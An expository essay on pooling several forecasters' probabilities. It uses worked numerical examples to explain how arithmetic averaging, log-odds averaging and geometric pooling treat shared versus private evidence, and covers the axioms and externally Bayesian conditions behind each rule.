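# Shared and Independent Evidence in Pooled Probabilities: What Averaging Credences Gets Wrong

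## Shared and private evidence behind a reported probability

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities for an event into one. Statisticians and economists call the same problem forecast aggregation. It comes up when a climate panel has to give a government one figure, when jurors disagree about the facts of a case, and when a central bank combines many economists' predictions of inflation. Most institutions take some kind of average, and Satopää (2017) remarks in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* that real examples of other methods are hard to find.

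Averaging uses only the probabilities people report, not the evidence behind them. Members of a group usually share some of that evidence and hold some privately. How strongly their probabilities jointly support a conclusion depends on how much of the evidence is shared. A small constructed example shows this dependence exactly.

### Three forecasters who all report 50%

Three forecasters estimate the probability that a drug will be approved. Regulators have approved one in five comparable drugs, so all three start from a common prior of 20%, the probability they assign before seeing any evidence about this drug. They all then read a published trial summary, which is somewhat encouraging. Each forecaster also has one favourable piece of evidence that the other two lack: the factory's inspection record, side-effect data from an earlier trial, or a conversation with a former regulator. All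 three end up with a credence (a degree of belief in a proposition, stated as a probability) of 50%.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 20% probability is 20 to 80, or 1:4. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that evidence if the event will happen divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Suppose that summaries as encouraging as this one appear for 60% of drugs that win approval and 30% of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the summary doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, or about 33%. Suppose each private item has the same 60% and 30% rates, and so also a ratio of 2. It then doubles its owner's odds from 1:2 to 1:1, the reported 50%.

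Someone who held all the evidence would apply the public summary once and each private item once:

1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4/1

Odds of 4:1 equal a probability of 80%, which is the right answer for the group's evidence and well above every individual report. Any average of the three reports gives 50%.

Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication into addition. The prior of 1:4 has log-odds of −1.39, and each item with a likelihood ratio of 2 adds 0.69.

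| Evidence used | Odds | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common prior only | 1:4 | −1.39 | 20% |
| Plus the public summary | 1:2 | −0.69 | 33% |
| Plus one private item (what each forecaster reports) | 1:1 | 0 | 50% |
| Plus two private items | 2:1 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Plus all three private items | 4:1 | 1.39 | 80% |

A forecaster's log-odds are the prior's log-odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence the forecaster has seen. For this reason, Neyman (2024), in the computer science doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes log-odds as "units of the strength of Bayesian evidence." For a given report, the evidence term depends on the prior. A report of 50% has log-odds of zero, but it can still reflect evidence, with a gain of 1.39 from a prior of 20% or a loss of 1.39 from a prior of 80%.

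None of the three forecasters has made a mistake in reporting 50%. A forecaster is calibrated when events given probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, state the exact condition, which is that the forecast must always equal the probability of the event given that forecast. When the forecaster with the inspection record has seen favourable evidence and reports 50%, both colleagues also have favourable evidence 22.5% of the time. In those cases all three report 50%, and the drug is approved 80% of the time. In the other 77.5% of cases, at least one colleague has unfavourable evidence, and the drug is approved about 41% of the time. The overall approval rate is therefore 50%, so this forecaster is calibrated, as are the other two.

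The Brier score measures the difference in accuracy. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. When all three say 50%, a pooled forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A pooled forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens, which it does four times in five, and 0.64 if it does not, an average of 0.16.

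Calibration alone is a weak virtue, though. Someone who said 20% about every drug would be calibrated and would help nobody choose between them.

### Evidence that overlaps

Shared evidence is evidence that every forecaster in the group has used, like the trial summary. Private evidence is evidence that only one forecaster has used. Partly shared evidence is evidence that some forecasters have used and others have not. Satopää observes that evidence overlaps in complicated ways in real groups, with two people knowing something that a third does not.

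In the drug case, small changes in how much evidence the forecasters share can change the correct pooled probability substantially, even though all three still report 50%. If two of them had read the same inspection record, the group would have two separate items besides the public summary, and the correct probability would be 67%. If all three had read that record, it would be 50%. If there had been no public summary and each forecaster had an independent private item with a likelihood ratio of 4, the combined odds would be 16:1, or 94%.

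Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, make the same point with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Somebody draws a coin at random and flips it. A forecaster who sees it land heads should give probability 2/3 to its being the two-headed coin. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the right pooled probability is also 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin, both landing heads, it is 4/5. The two reports are identical in both cases, so anyone who pools them has to make an assumption about how much the evidence overlaps.

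The log-odds from private evidence add only if the pieces of evidence are also conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth of the matter is fixed, learning one gives no information about another. Good evidence is nearly always correlated when the truth is not fixed. In the drug case, a forecaster who has read only the summary should expect any given colleague to hold a favourable item with probability 40%. If she then finds a favourable item herself, she should raise that probability to 45%, because approval now looks more likely. This correlation does no harm, because, as Neyman notes, adding up the forecasters' movements from the prior in log-odds gives exactly the right answer if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent.

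Different people can hold different evidence that fails this test. Suppose two forecasters each hear a favourable tip from a different journalist. Each tip is private, but both journalists rely on the same official, whose favourable word has a likelihood ratio of 2 (60% against 30%, as before), and each journalist independently garbles the official's view one time in ten. One tip then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. Treating the tips as independent would give 2.9 for the pair, but the correct figure is 1.96. Even a hundred journalists relying on the same official could not raise the combined ratio above 2.

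One of Neyman's examples shows a subtler failure. A coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and two forecasters estimate the chance that tomorrow's flip will land heads. Each sees a different past flip land heads and moves from 1/2 to 2/3. Adding their evidence in log-odds would give 4/5, as in the basket case, but the right answer is 3/4. Both past flips depend on the bias, which tomorrow's result would not fully reveal, so they remain correlated even given that result.

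Forecasters can also know more together than their separate reports show. Suppose an event happens exactly when two fair coins land differently, and each forecaster sees one of the coins. Each must report 50%, but together they have enough information to know the answer for certain. Neyman uses this as the standard example of evidence whose parts complement each other. No formula could recover the answer from two reports of 50%. Satopää and colleagues distinguish two benchmarks for a pooled forecast: the probability given everything the forecasters used, and the probability given only what their reports reveal. In the drug case, both are 80% for a person who knows how the evidence is arranged. In the two-coin case, the first is 0% or 100% and the second is 50%.

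Forecasters may not know how their evidence overlaps. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) contains an example in which experts' combined information would make a hypothesis certain. But if the experts all wrongly believe that their private information comes from a single source, they settle on a probability far below 1.

### Why two people report different numbers

Two people may report different probabilities because they have different evidence, and this is the only explanation for the gap that gives a reason to add their evidence together. Satopää and colleagues assume that forecasters share one probability model and differ only in the information they use. People may use different information even when they have access to the same sources. If two people watch the same campaign speech, and one attends to its content and the other to the audience's reaction, then for the purposes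 of pooling, each has evidence about the election that the other lacks.

Forecasters may also report different probabilities because they started from different priors. For example, two forecasters might have read only the trial summary and agree that it doubles the odds. If one began at 1:4 and the other at 1:1, they would report 33% and 67%. Their reports differ only because their priors did, and a pool should count the summary once because it is the same evidence for both. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) suggest first choosing a group prior, such as a geometric average of the individual priors, which they consider reasonable, and then updating it on any private evidence. They concede that this requires a lot of information, since someone has to find out each person's prior.

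Two people may also start from the same prior, use the same evidence, and disagree about its strength. If one forecaster thinks the trial summary has a likelihood ratio of 2 and another thinks it has a ratio of 3, a sensible group figure lies between those values. Multiplying them to get 6 would count one document twice. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) discusses an example with the same structure, the philosopher David Christensen's restaurant bill. Two friends with the same information about the bill agree on the tip and on an equal split, but calculate different shares, $43 and $45.

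Philosophers disagree about whether two people with the same evidence can rationally assign different probabilities to an event. Defenders of the uniqueness thesis hold that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to a proposition, so at least one of the two probabilities must be unjustified. Permissivists hold that both can be fully rational, a view that Elkin and Pettigrew trace to the statistician L. J. Savage. The dispute matters less for pooling than it might seem, because on either view the disagreement adds no new evidence about the event.

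Agreement between people who share the same evidence can still justify more confidence. If both friends had separately arrived at $43 from the same bill, each would have good reason to be surer of it. But their agreement is evidence that they did the sum correctly, and it can't justify more confidence than the bill itself supports. Similarly, if ten analysts agree that the trial summary doubles the odds, the figure of 2 becomes more trustworthy, but the summary does not become evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,024.

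Averaging works fairly well for this last kind of disagreement. In the measurement-error model, every forecaster estimates the same ideal probability from the same data and makes independent errors, which tend to cancel in an average. Satopää and colleagues find it hard to believe that real forecasters work this way. Most groups probably show a mixture of all three explanations, and a group's history gives some indication of the proportions. Dietrich and List point out that people who have deliberated together before reporting will have shared much of their private information. People who have never spoken may have little in common beyond background knowledge.

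### What the pooled number is for

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. If three climate experts report credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the arithmetic average is 0.5. A weighted average could move the result toward whichever expert seems most competent. Other rules multiply the probabilities or average them on a different scale, and choosing a rule requires knowing what the result is for.

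Dietrich and List distinguish procedural from epistemic justifications for a pool. A pool is justified procedurally if it fairly represents the group's opinions, and epistemically if it reflects the relevant evidence and tracks the truth. When some members are more reliable than others, equal weights may be fairer, but giving more weight to the more competent members is better for tracking the truth.

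They also differ in the drug case, where all three forecasters are equally competent. The correct summary of what the forecasters think is 50%, and a journalist who wrote that the group puts the chance of approval at 80% would attribute to them a view that none of them holds. Each forecaster, going only on her own evidence, would also expect a forecast of 80% to do worse than her own, with a Brier score of 0.34 rather than 0.25. Elkin and Pettigrew give weight to this kind of objection when the members must be able to stand behind the group's credence. They discuss an article on scholarly opinion about who wrote Shakespeare's plays, and a lawsuit that depends on what a company's executives believed.

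Elkin and Pettigrew call their condition for the other aim Evidence Pooling. If everyone starts from the same prior and updates on private evidence, pooling the results should give the same probability as updating that prior on all the evidence at once. For the three forecasters, that probability is 80%. In Neyman's example, a hurricane is approaching Miami, three weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of a direct hit, and the governor must decide whether to evacuate. The governor needs the probability that the combined evidence supports, whether or not any single model would produce it.

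## What the arithmetic average does to each kind of evidence

Linear pooling is the general form of averaging probabilities. The group's probability for an event is the weighted sum of its members' probabilities, where each member has a fixed, non-negative weight and the weights sum to 1. Equal weights give the arithmetic average. Dietrich and List trace the rule back to Stone in 1961, or even to Laplace.

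Critics often say that averaging double-counts shared evidence. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* describes how people who share information tend to make correlated errors, which limit how accurate their average can be. Satopää thinks that double-counting is not quite the right description of the problem. Calculating how much each item of evidence counts in an average shows that he is right about most forecasts of yes-or-no events, but not about every kind of estimate.

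### How much each item counts

In the drug example, the log-odds of each report combine the prior (−1.39), the public summary (0.69) and one private item (0.69). Averaging the three reports gives

−1.39 + 0.69 + (0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69)/3 ≈ 0

which is 50%, not the 80% that all the evidence supports. The prior and the summary appear in all three reports, so after adding and dividing by three they count once, as they should. Each private item appears in one report, so it counts one third.

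The same reasoning applies to any group that averages log-odds with equal weights. An item that k of n forecasters hold gets a weight of k/n, but it should get a weight of 1 if the items are independent given the outcome. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives the same result when the reports are identical, as here, and a similar result when they are not too far apart.

Suppose ten people start from a prior of 50%. Nine of them rely on the same article and say 80%. The tenth has not read it and says 20%, based on independent contrary evidence that is equally strong. The average is 74%. The article multiplies the odds by 4 and the contrary evidence divides them by 4, so the right answer is 50%. An average of log-odds gives the article a weight of 0.9 and the contrary evidence a weight of 0.1, when each should have a weight of 1. The average is too high because the contrary evidence has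 so little weight. If ninety-nine people had relied on the article instead of nine, the average would be 79.4%, even though the extra readers would have added no evidence.

An average can also give shared evidence too much weight in absolute terms. Suppose ten people want to know how often a bent coin lands heads. They all watch the same 10 tosses, which include 8 heads. Each then makes 10 private tosses and gets 5 heads. Ignoring priors, each person reports 13/20, or 65%, so the average is 65%. But the group has seen 58 heads in 110 tosses, which gives 52.7%.

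Each person gives every toss she has seen a weight of 1/20. In the average, a shared toss keeps that weight, while a private toss's weight falls to 1/200. Someone who had seen all 110 tosses would give each one a weight of 1/110. The 10 shared tosses therefore get half the total weight in the average when they should get 9%.

The coin and drug examples differ in how new evidence affects the weight of old evidence. When independent items bear on a yes-or-no event, a second item adds to the log-odds without changing the first item's contribution. When people estimate a frequency, each new toss reduces the weight of the earlier ones. Each person in the coin example gives the shared tosses the weight appropriate to a sample of 20, and averaging keeps that weight even though the group has a sample of 110. Adding people makes the mismatch worse. With a thousand people, all with the same private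 results, the average would still be 65%, but the combined tosses would give 50.0%. The paper on crowds describes this kind of correlated error.

The average can also be too low. If the shared tosses had included 5 heads and each private run had included 8, everyone would again have reported 65%, but the combined record would have been 85 heads in 110 tosses, or 77.3%. Nobody could tell from the reports alone which situation had occurred.

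In a group of n, averaging therefore always overweights shared evidence relative to private evidence by a factor of n. It overweights shared evidence in absolute terms only in problems like the coin, where the weights must add up to a fixed total.

Satopää shows that deliberate double-counting can improve a forecast. In his example, three interns independently predict how far a quantity will be from its long-run average. Two experts both see the first intern's prediction. One also sees the second intern's, and the other sees the third's. Each expert reports the sum of the two predictions she has seen, but the ideal forecast is the sum of all three. An equal average of the reports gives the shared prediction full weight and each of the other two half weight.

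Someone who has only the two reports can't separate the common part from the rest, because any weight on a report applies to both parts of it. But the weights don't have to sum to 1. If the three interns' predictions vary equally, the best choice is to multiply each expert's report by 2/3 and add the results. The common intern's prediction then gets a weight of 4/3, which is too much, and each of the others gets 2/3, which is closer to the ideal than the 1/2 they get from averaging. The mean squared distance from the ideal forecast is a third smaller than with averaging.

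This matters little when the group shares nearly all its evidence. At a country fair in Plymouth in 1906, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their mean guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Satopää points out that they were all looking at the same ox, so their guesses differed mostly because of errors, and averaging lost little private information. In many other settings, he argues, the evidence that every member holds probably shrinks as the group grows, so an average underweights more and more of what the group knows.

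### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated if it puts weight on at least two forecasts that sometimes differ. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too close to the middle. They conclude that it needs recalibrating even when every individual forecast is calibrated.

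The drug example shows the effect. Among drugs with an encouraging public summary, a forecaster whose private item is unfavourable reports 22% instead of 50%. Over many such drugs, the group's reports and the outcomes look like this:

| Favourable private items | How often this happens | Average of the three reports | Share of these drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 22% | 9% |
| One | 39% | 31% | 25% |
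| Two | 27% | 41% | 53% |
| Three | 9% | 50% | 80% |

The average is right overall, since its mean across all the drugs and the approval rate are both one in three. But it ranges only from 22% to 50%, while the approval rates range from 9% to 80%, so low averages should be lower and high ones higher.

Let a be the average forecast and D the mean squared distance between the individual forecasts and a, which measures how much the forecasters disagree. Whatever the outcome, the Brier score of a equals the members' mean Brier score minus D, so the average beats its typical member. If an event has probability p, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). For the average, this expected score is a(1 − a), which equals the mean of the members' expected scores plus D. If the members are calibrated, their actual scores match their expected scores over the long run. The average therefore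 scores better than a(1 − a) by twice the typical value of D, which means it is not calibrated.

In the drug example, D averages 0.011. Individual forecasters have a Brier score of 0.204, and their average scores 0.192. If the average's probabilities were calibrated, its expected score would be 0.215. Reporting the approval rates in the last column would score 0.173, so averaging achieves a little more than a third of the possible improvement over the individual forecasters.

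Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves both steps for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score and also covers forecasts of quantities such as inflation. The result requires only that each member's average score match the score expected from that member's forecasts, which is a weaker condition than full calibration. It also implies that the more a group's members disagree, the more the group gains from averaging and the more underconfident its average is.

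A larger group does not fix underconfidence. Suppose a thousand forecasters each had an independent piece of private evidence about the drug, with the same 60% and 30% rates as before. If the drug were going to be approved, about 600 of them would report 50% and the rest 22%, for an average of 39%. If it were going to fail, about 300 would report 50%, for an average of 31%. Anyone who knew these rates could tell almost for certain whether the drug would be approved by checking which of the two figures the average was closer to, but the average itself would still be far from 0% or 100%. Satopää proves a similar result for forecasters who make random errors. Under mild conditions, the errors cancel as the group grows, and the average settles on a typical forecast rather than the forecast that all the group's information supports.

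He also extends the result beyond arithmetic averages to any rule that gives a value strictly between the lowest and highest reports whenever the reports differ. In practice this covers the median, the geometric mean, and trimmed means, which drop the highest and lowest reports. If the forecasters are calibrated, sometimes disagree, and have finite amounts of information, no such rule can use everything their reports reveal.

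The word "strictly" matters, as Satopää shows with a die. Two people forecast whether it has landed on an even number. One knows only whether it shows a 1, and the other only whether it shows a 6. When it shows neither, they report 60% and 40%, and the right answer is 50%, which is also the average. When it shows a 1, they report 0% and 40%, which average to 20%, but the right answer is 0%. A rule that stays within the range of the reports can give the right answer every time here, provided that it may sometimes adopt the lowest or highest report.

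All this assumes calibrated forecasters, but many people are overconfident. Their reports are too extreme, and averaging pulls the result back toward the middle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites 2004 work by Hora showing, in theory and on data, that a linear pool can be better calibrated than its members when they tend to be overconfident. This is a good practical reason to average, but the caution that averaging adds need not match the forecasters' overconfidence. Satopää notes that averages were still too cautious in the Good Judgment Project, a large collection of forecasts about world events.

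### The axioms behind linear pooling

Linear pooling can also be defended without scores, by setting out conditions that any reasonable pooling rule should meet and finding which rules meet them. Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 did this with two conditions, which Dietrich and List call eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Eventwise independence requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires the group to adopt the members' opinions if they are all the same. When there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that meet both conditions.

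The core of the argument is that probabilities must add up. Take three outcomes, A, B and C, of which exactly one will happen. The group's probability for "A or B" must equal its probability for A plus its probability for B. By eventwise independence, it must also depend only on the members' probabilities for "A or B". A rule that satisfies both requirements for every possible set of reports, and always stays between 0 and 1, must be a weighted sum. Unanimity then requires the weights to sum to 1.

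*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online forum post, gives an example where other pooling rules produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Three experts consider three possible outcomes. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the probabilities gives each outcome one third. Averaging the log-odds for each outcome separately gives about 32.5% each, a total of about 97.5%. Taking the median gives 25% each, a total of only 75%.

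Rescaling the figures to total 100% would make the group's probability for A depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C. In the discussion below the post, a defender of averaging objects that the probability of A would predictably rise from 32.5% to 33.3% just because somebody asked two more questions. This problem doesn't arise for a single yes-or-no question. The median of three reports then satisfies both conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the average in that case.

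Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for eventwise independence. It lets a panel split a complicated problem into single events and pool them one at a time. It also prevents anyone from manipulating the result by changing the list of questions, since adding "hail" to the agenda can't affect the panel's probability of snow. However, it requires each member's weight to be the same for every event. A panel might want its oceanographer to count for more on sea ice and its chemist on emissions, but weights that vary by event can produce probabilities that violate additivity.

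Dietrich and List also raise several objections to linear pooling. When a group assigns a probability to an artificial combination such as "snow or wind", it is hard to see why it should ignore what members think about snow and about wind separately. Linear pooling can also create correlations that no member believes in. Suppose two experts agree that two events are independent, but one gives each event a 90% chance and the other gives each a 10% chance. The average gives each event 50% and gives both together 41%, the mean of 81% and 1%. Independence would require 25%. Dietrich and List do not treat this as decisive. They note that geometric and multiplicative pools also fail to preserve independence, and they doubt that a group should preserve it when it is merely accidental.

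Dietrich and List's most serious objection to linear pooling is that it may not properly incorporate the information behind the reports. Its result can depend on whether the group learns a public fact before or after pooling. Unanimity preservation is also a problem, because it would force the pooled probability in the drug example to stay at 50%. They find this condition compelling if the aim is to represent the members' opinions, and they conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification but not an epistemic one.

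Krüger strengthens the procedural case. He measures the distance between two forecasts by how much worse one would be expected to score if the other were correct. With the Brier score, the linear pool has the smallest average distance from the members' forecasts, so it suits someone who wants the most central summary of a group's opinions.

### When one forecaster is right and nobody knows which

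However, averaging gives the right answer for the evidence in a situation that the forum post describes. One of several experts gives well-calibrated probabilities that take account of all the available information, and the others' reports add nothing useful to hers. Nobody can tell which expert she is, even after hearing the numbers. To get the probability of the event, multiply each expert's chance of being the good one by the probability that expert gives, then add the results. If the chances are equal, this is the plain average, which is 5.5% for two experts who say 1% and 10%.

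Each weight in such an average is the probability that a given expert is right, and the weights have to sum to 1 because exactly one expert is. In the drug example, all three forecasters are right about their own evidence, so their evidence should be added together. The same distinction applies to the governor's three hurricane models. If the models rest on incompatible assumptions about the atmosphere, and exactly one set is correct, with each equally likely, the governor should use their average, 35%. If each model has taken in observations that the others lack, there is no particular reason to expect 35% to be right. The 41% for two events is also correct if exactly one expert is right, because the first event would be evidence in favor of the more confident expert.

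Averaging probabilities looks especially sensible when forecasters disagree enormously. Suppose one surveyor says that a building has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says 0.00000000001%, or one in ten trillion. The average is 25%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives about one in three million, which would wrongly make the building seem safe to sleep in. The second surveyor's figure presumably comes from a calculation that leaves out the chance that one of its assumptions is wrong, and that chance is far greater than one in ten trillion.

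The 50% is also hard to believe, because buildings that people rent out hardly ever have an even chance of collapsing overnight, so the first surveyor should get less weight than the second. But even if she has only a 1% chance of being right, the pooled probability is 0.5%, which is still much too high for anyone to stay. Making the second surveyor's estimate ten billion times smaller would hardly change that result.

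The weights should also change as evidence comes in. If the surveyors were equally credible at first and the building is still standing after ten nights, the chance that the first surveyor was right has fallen to about one in a thousand, and the probability of collapse the next night is about 0.05%. An average with fixed weights would still be 25%.

Averaging goes wrong when people already know something about who is likely to be right. A commenter on the forum post imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in 10. The average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. A reply points out that the same ten numbers could come from people estimating the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine people reason from the length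 of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in 10. In this case the tenth person is the one to believe. The average is the same for both questions, but it is too high by a factor of a million for the lottery and too low by a factor of ten for the virus.

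## Geometric pooling and the externally Bayesian condition

Suppose two forecasters put the chance of an event at 20% and 80%, and everyone then learns a fact that is four times as probable if the event will happen as if it won't. If the group averages the reports first, it gets 50%, and updating on the fact raises this to 80%. If each forecaster updates on the fact first, their reports rise to 50% and 94%, which average 72%. The results differ only because the two steps were done in a different order.

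Geometric pooling gives 80% whether the group updates before or after pooling. It suits groups whose members have the same evidence and interpret it differently, but it gives too little weight to members' private evidence.

### Averaging log-odds

A geometric pool starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. For each possibility, raise each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, then multiply the results. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The products usually add up to less than 1, so the last step is to divide each of them by their total:

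pooled probability of a possibility = c × P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ × … × Pₙ^wₙ

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the members' probabilities for that possibility, w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and c is the rescaling factor, which is the same for every possibility.

If two equally weighted forecasters give "yes" probabilities of 10% and 50%, the geometric means are √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 for "yes" and √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.671 for "no". These total 0.894, and dividing each by the total gives pooled probabilities of 25% for "yes" and 75% for "no". The arithmetic average for "yes" would be 30%.

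For a yes-or-no question, the pooled probability can be calculated without rescaling, because the rescaling factor cancels when the probability of "yes" is divided by the probability of "no". The pooled odds are therefore the geometric mean of the members' odds, and the pooled log-odds are the average of their log-odds. For example, odds of 1:9 and 1:1 have log-odds of −2.20 and 0, which average to −1.10. This corresponds to odds of 1:3, or a probability of 25%.

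### Pooling before or after the news

A rule is externally Bayesian if the group gets the same result whether it learns a public fact before or after pooling. The example at the start of this section looks like this:

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Arithmetic average | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fact | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| After both forecasters update | 50% | 94% | 72% | 80% |
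| Pool first, then update the pool | | | 80% | 80% |

The term comes from the statistician Albert Madansky's *Externally Bayesian Groups* (RAND, 1964), which treats it as an axiom of group rationality that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. Dietrich and List add a practical reason for the condition. If the order of pooling and updating matters, anyone who controls when a fact comes out can influence the group's probability. In the example, a chairman who wanted a high figure would withhold the fact until the panel had averaged its reports.

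Geometric pooling meets the condition because its weights sum to 1. A public fact multiplies each member's probability for a possibility by the same likelihood L, apart from rescaling. In the pool, member 1 contributes a factor of L^w₁, member 2 a factor of L^w₂, and so on, and the product of these factors is L^(w₁ + … + wₙ) = L. Updating the pool itself also multiplies it by L, so updating before or after pooling gives the same result. In log-odds, the fact adds 1.39 to every report, so any weighted average of the reports also rises by 1.39.

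The weights have to sum to 1 only when evidence can count against a possibility without ruling it out. Elkin and Pettigrew define the condition for a proposition that everyone learns with certainty, so each L is 1 for the possibilities that remain and 0 for those that the proposition rules out. Raising 1 or 0 to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so rules whose weights sum to more than 1 also satisfy their condition.

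Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions geometric pooling is the only formula that meets the externally Bayesian condition. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the formulas that meet it and found conditions under which the pool must be proportional to a geometric average. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, give an exact version for continuous quantities such as temperature, in which geometric pools are the only externally Bayesian rules that make the group's probability density at each value depend, apart from rescaling, only on the members' densities at that value.

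Without an extra assumption of this kind, geometric pooling is not the only externally Bayesian rule. For a yes-or-no question, taking the median of three reports also qualifies, as does always adopting the highest, because a public fact multiplies all three odds by the same number and so preserves their order. Dietrich and List consider the extra assumptions technical and not compelling in their own right, so the theorems are a better argument against linear pooling than for geometric pooling.

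Elkin and Pettigrew also doubt that a group should always want the condition. Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horse racing, but Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in a newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better track record, so it seems natural to give him more weight in today's forecast, but an externally Bayesian geometric pool has to keep the old weights.

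A linear pool can give the same answer in both orders if its weights change in this way. Raiffa showed in 1968 that each member's new weight must be proportional to the old weight times the probability the member gave the fact. Suppose the fact in the opening example had a probability of 80% if the event was going to happen and 20% if it wasn't. The forecaster who said 20% would have given the fact a probability of 32%, and the other forecaster 68%. With those weights, the updated reports of 50% and 94% average to 80%. As with the two surveyors, this is the right adjustment if exactly one forecaster has the correct probabilities. If both are competent and judged the same evidence a little differently, one surprise is much weaker evidence about whose judgement is better.

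### Same evidence, different readings

Three analysts start from odds of 1:4 and read the same trial summary. They judge its likelihood ratio to be 2, 3 and 4.5, so they report probabilities of 33%, 43% and 53%. The geometric pool is 43%, the same result as updating the common prior once with a ratio of 3, the geometric mean of the three judgements. Geometric pooling therefore counts the summary only once. If all three had judged the ratio to be 3, their reports and the pool would all have been 43%.

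Dietrich and List argue that a pool should return a unanimous report unchanged when everyone has the same information. But if every expert on a climate panel reports 90%, and each moved up from a much lower prior because of different private information, the group's probability should be above 90%, whereas a geometric pool gives 90%.

The externally Bayesian condition causes this failure. In the drug example, the private items raise all three reports from 33% to 50%, as would one more public document with a likelihood ratio of 2. A rule that uses only the reports cannot distinguish these cases. The condition therefore requires it to treat the change as one item with a ratio of 2, even though the group has three items with a combined ratio of 8.

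Krüger's argument that the linear pool is the most central summary of a group's opinions has a counterpart for the geometric pool. Koliander and colleagues measure the distance between forecasts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected loss in log score (the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome) from using one forecast when another is correct. The linear pool minimizes the average distance to the members' forecasts if those are treated as correct, and the geometric pool minimizes it if the group's forecast is. Neither choice is obviously right for a summary.

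### Sensors with unknown overlap

Because the members' weights sum to 1, a geometric pool never counts an item of evidence twice, even if nobody knows which members share it. But it gives private evidence too little weight.

Engineers accept this drawback when they combine readings from several sensors. In target tracking, each radar or camera produces its own probability distribution for the position of an aircraft or ship. Koliander and colleagues explain that the best way to combine these distributions requires a complete model of the observations, including any statistical dependence between sensors. Engineers often use a simpler method, typically geometric pooling, which they call log-linear pooling or Chernoff fusion. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, it is called covariance intersection. Overlap is hard to trace in a network where each sensor passes its estimate to its neighbours,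 because a sensor's own reading can come back to it as part of another sensor's estimate.

Suppose one radar locates a ship with an error variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and another has the reverse. Covariance intersection with equal weights averages the precisions, which are 1 divided by the variances, and gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction. In each direction, the combined estimate gives the more precise radar a weight of 0.9. The combined estimate's true variance is 0.9 if the radars' errors are independent and 1.44 if they are perfectly correlated, so the reported variance is too large in both cases. Engineers call such an estimate conservative because its reported variance is never smaller than its true variance.

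The guarantee is about precision, so a geometric pool may not be cautious about yes-or-no events. For the nine people who rely on one article and the tenth with equally strong contrary evidence, the geometric pool is 75%, slightly further from the correct 50% than the arithmetic average.

### Zeros, and how to divide the possibilities

If one forecaster gives a possibility zero probability, the pool does too, because any product that includes a zero is zero. If every possibility gets a zero from at least one forecaster, every product is zero and the pool is undefined. Dietrich and List therefore allow only forecasters who give every possibility a positive probability, and Koliander and colleagues impose a similar restriction.

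Banning exact zeros doesn't remove the problem, as the surveyor's one in ten trillion showed. Even in a larger group, one extremely low probability can pull the pool down sharply. If nine forecasters say 50% and a tenth says one in a million, the geometric pool is 20%, and if the tenth says one in a trillion, it falls to 6%. Tracking systems have a similar problem. Koliander and colleagues report that geometric pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, where a sensor fails to pick up a real target, and that linear pooling is more sensitive to clutter, or false alarms.

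The veto is sometimes correct. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe two people who consider the four possible results of two coin tosses. Both begin with probabilities of 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails and 1/6 for each mixed result. One then sees that the first toss is heads, and the other sees that the second is tails. The result must be heads then tails, and the geometric pool gives it a probability of 1. The arithmetic average gives it only 1/3, and gives 1/3 each to two heads and two tails, although one person has ruled out two tails and the other has ruled out two heads. The group should accept a zero that comes from an observation but not one that comes from overconfidence, and the geometric formula treats both the same way.

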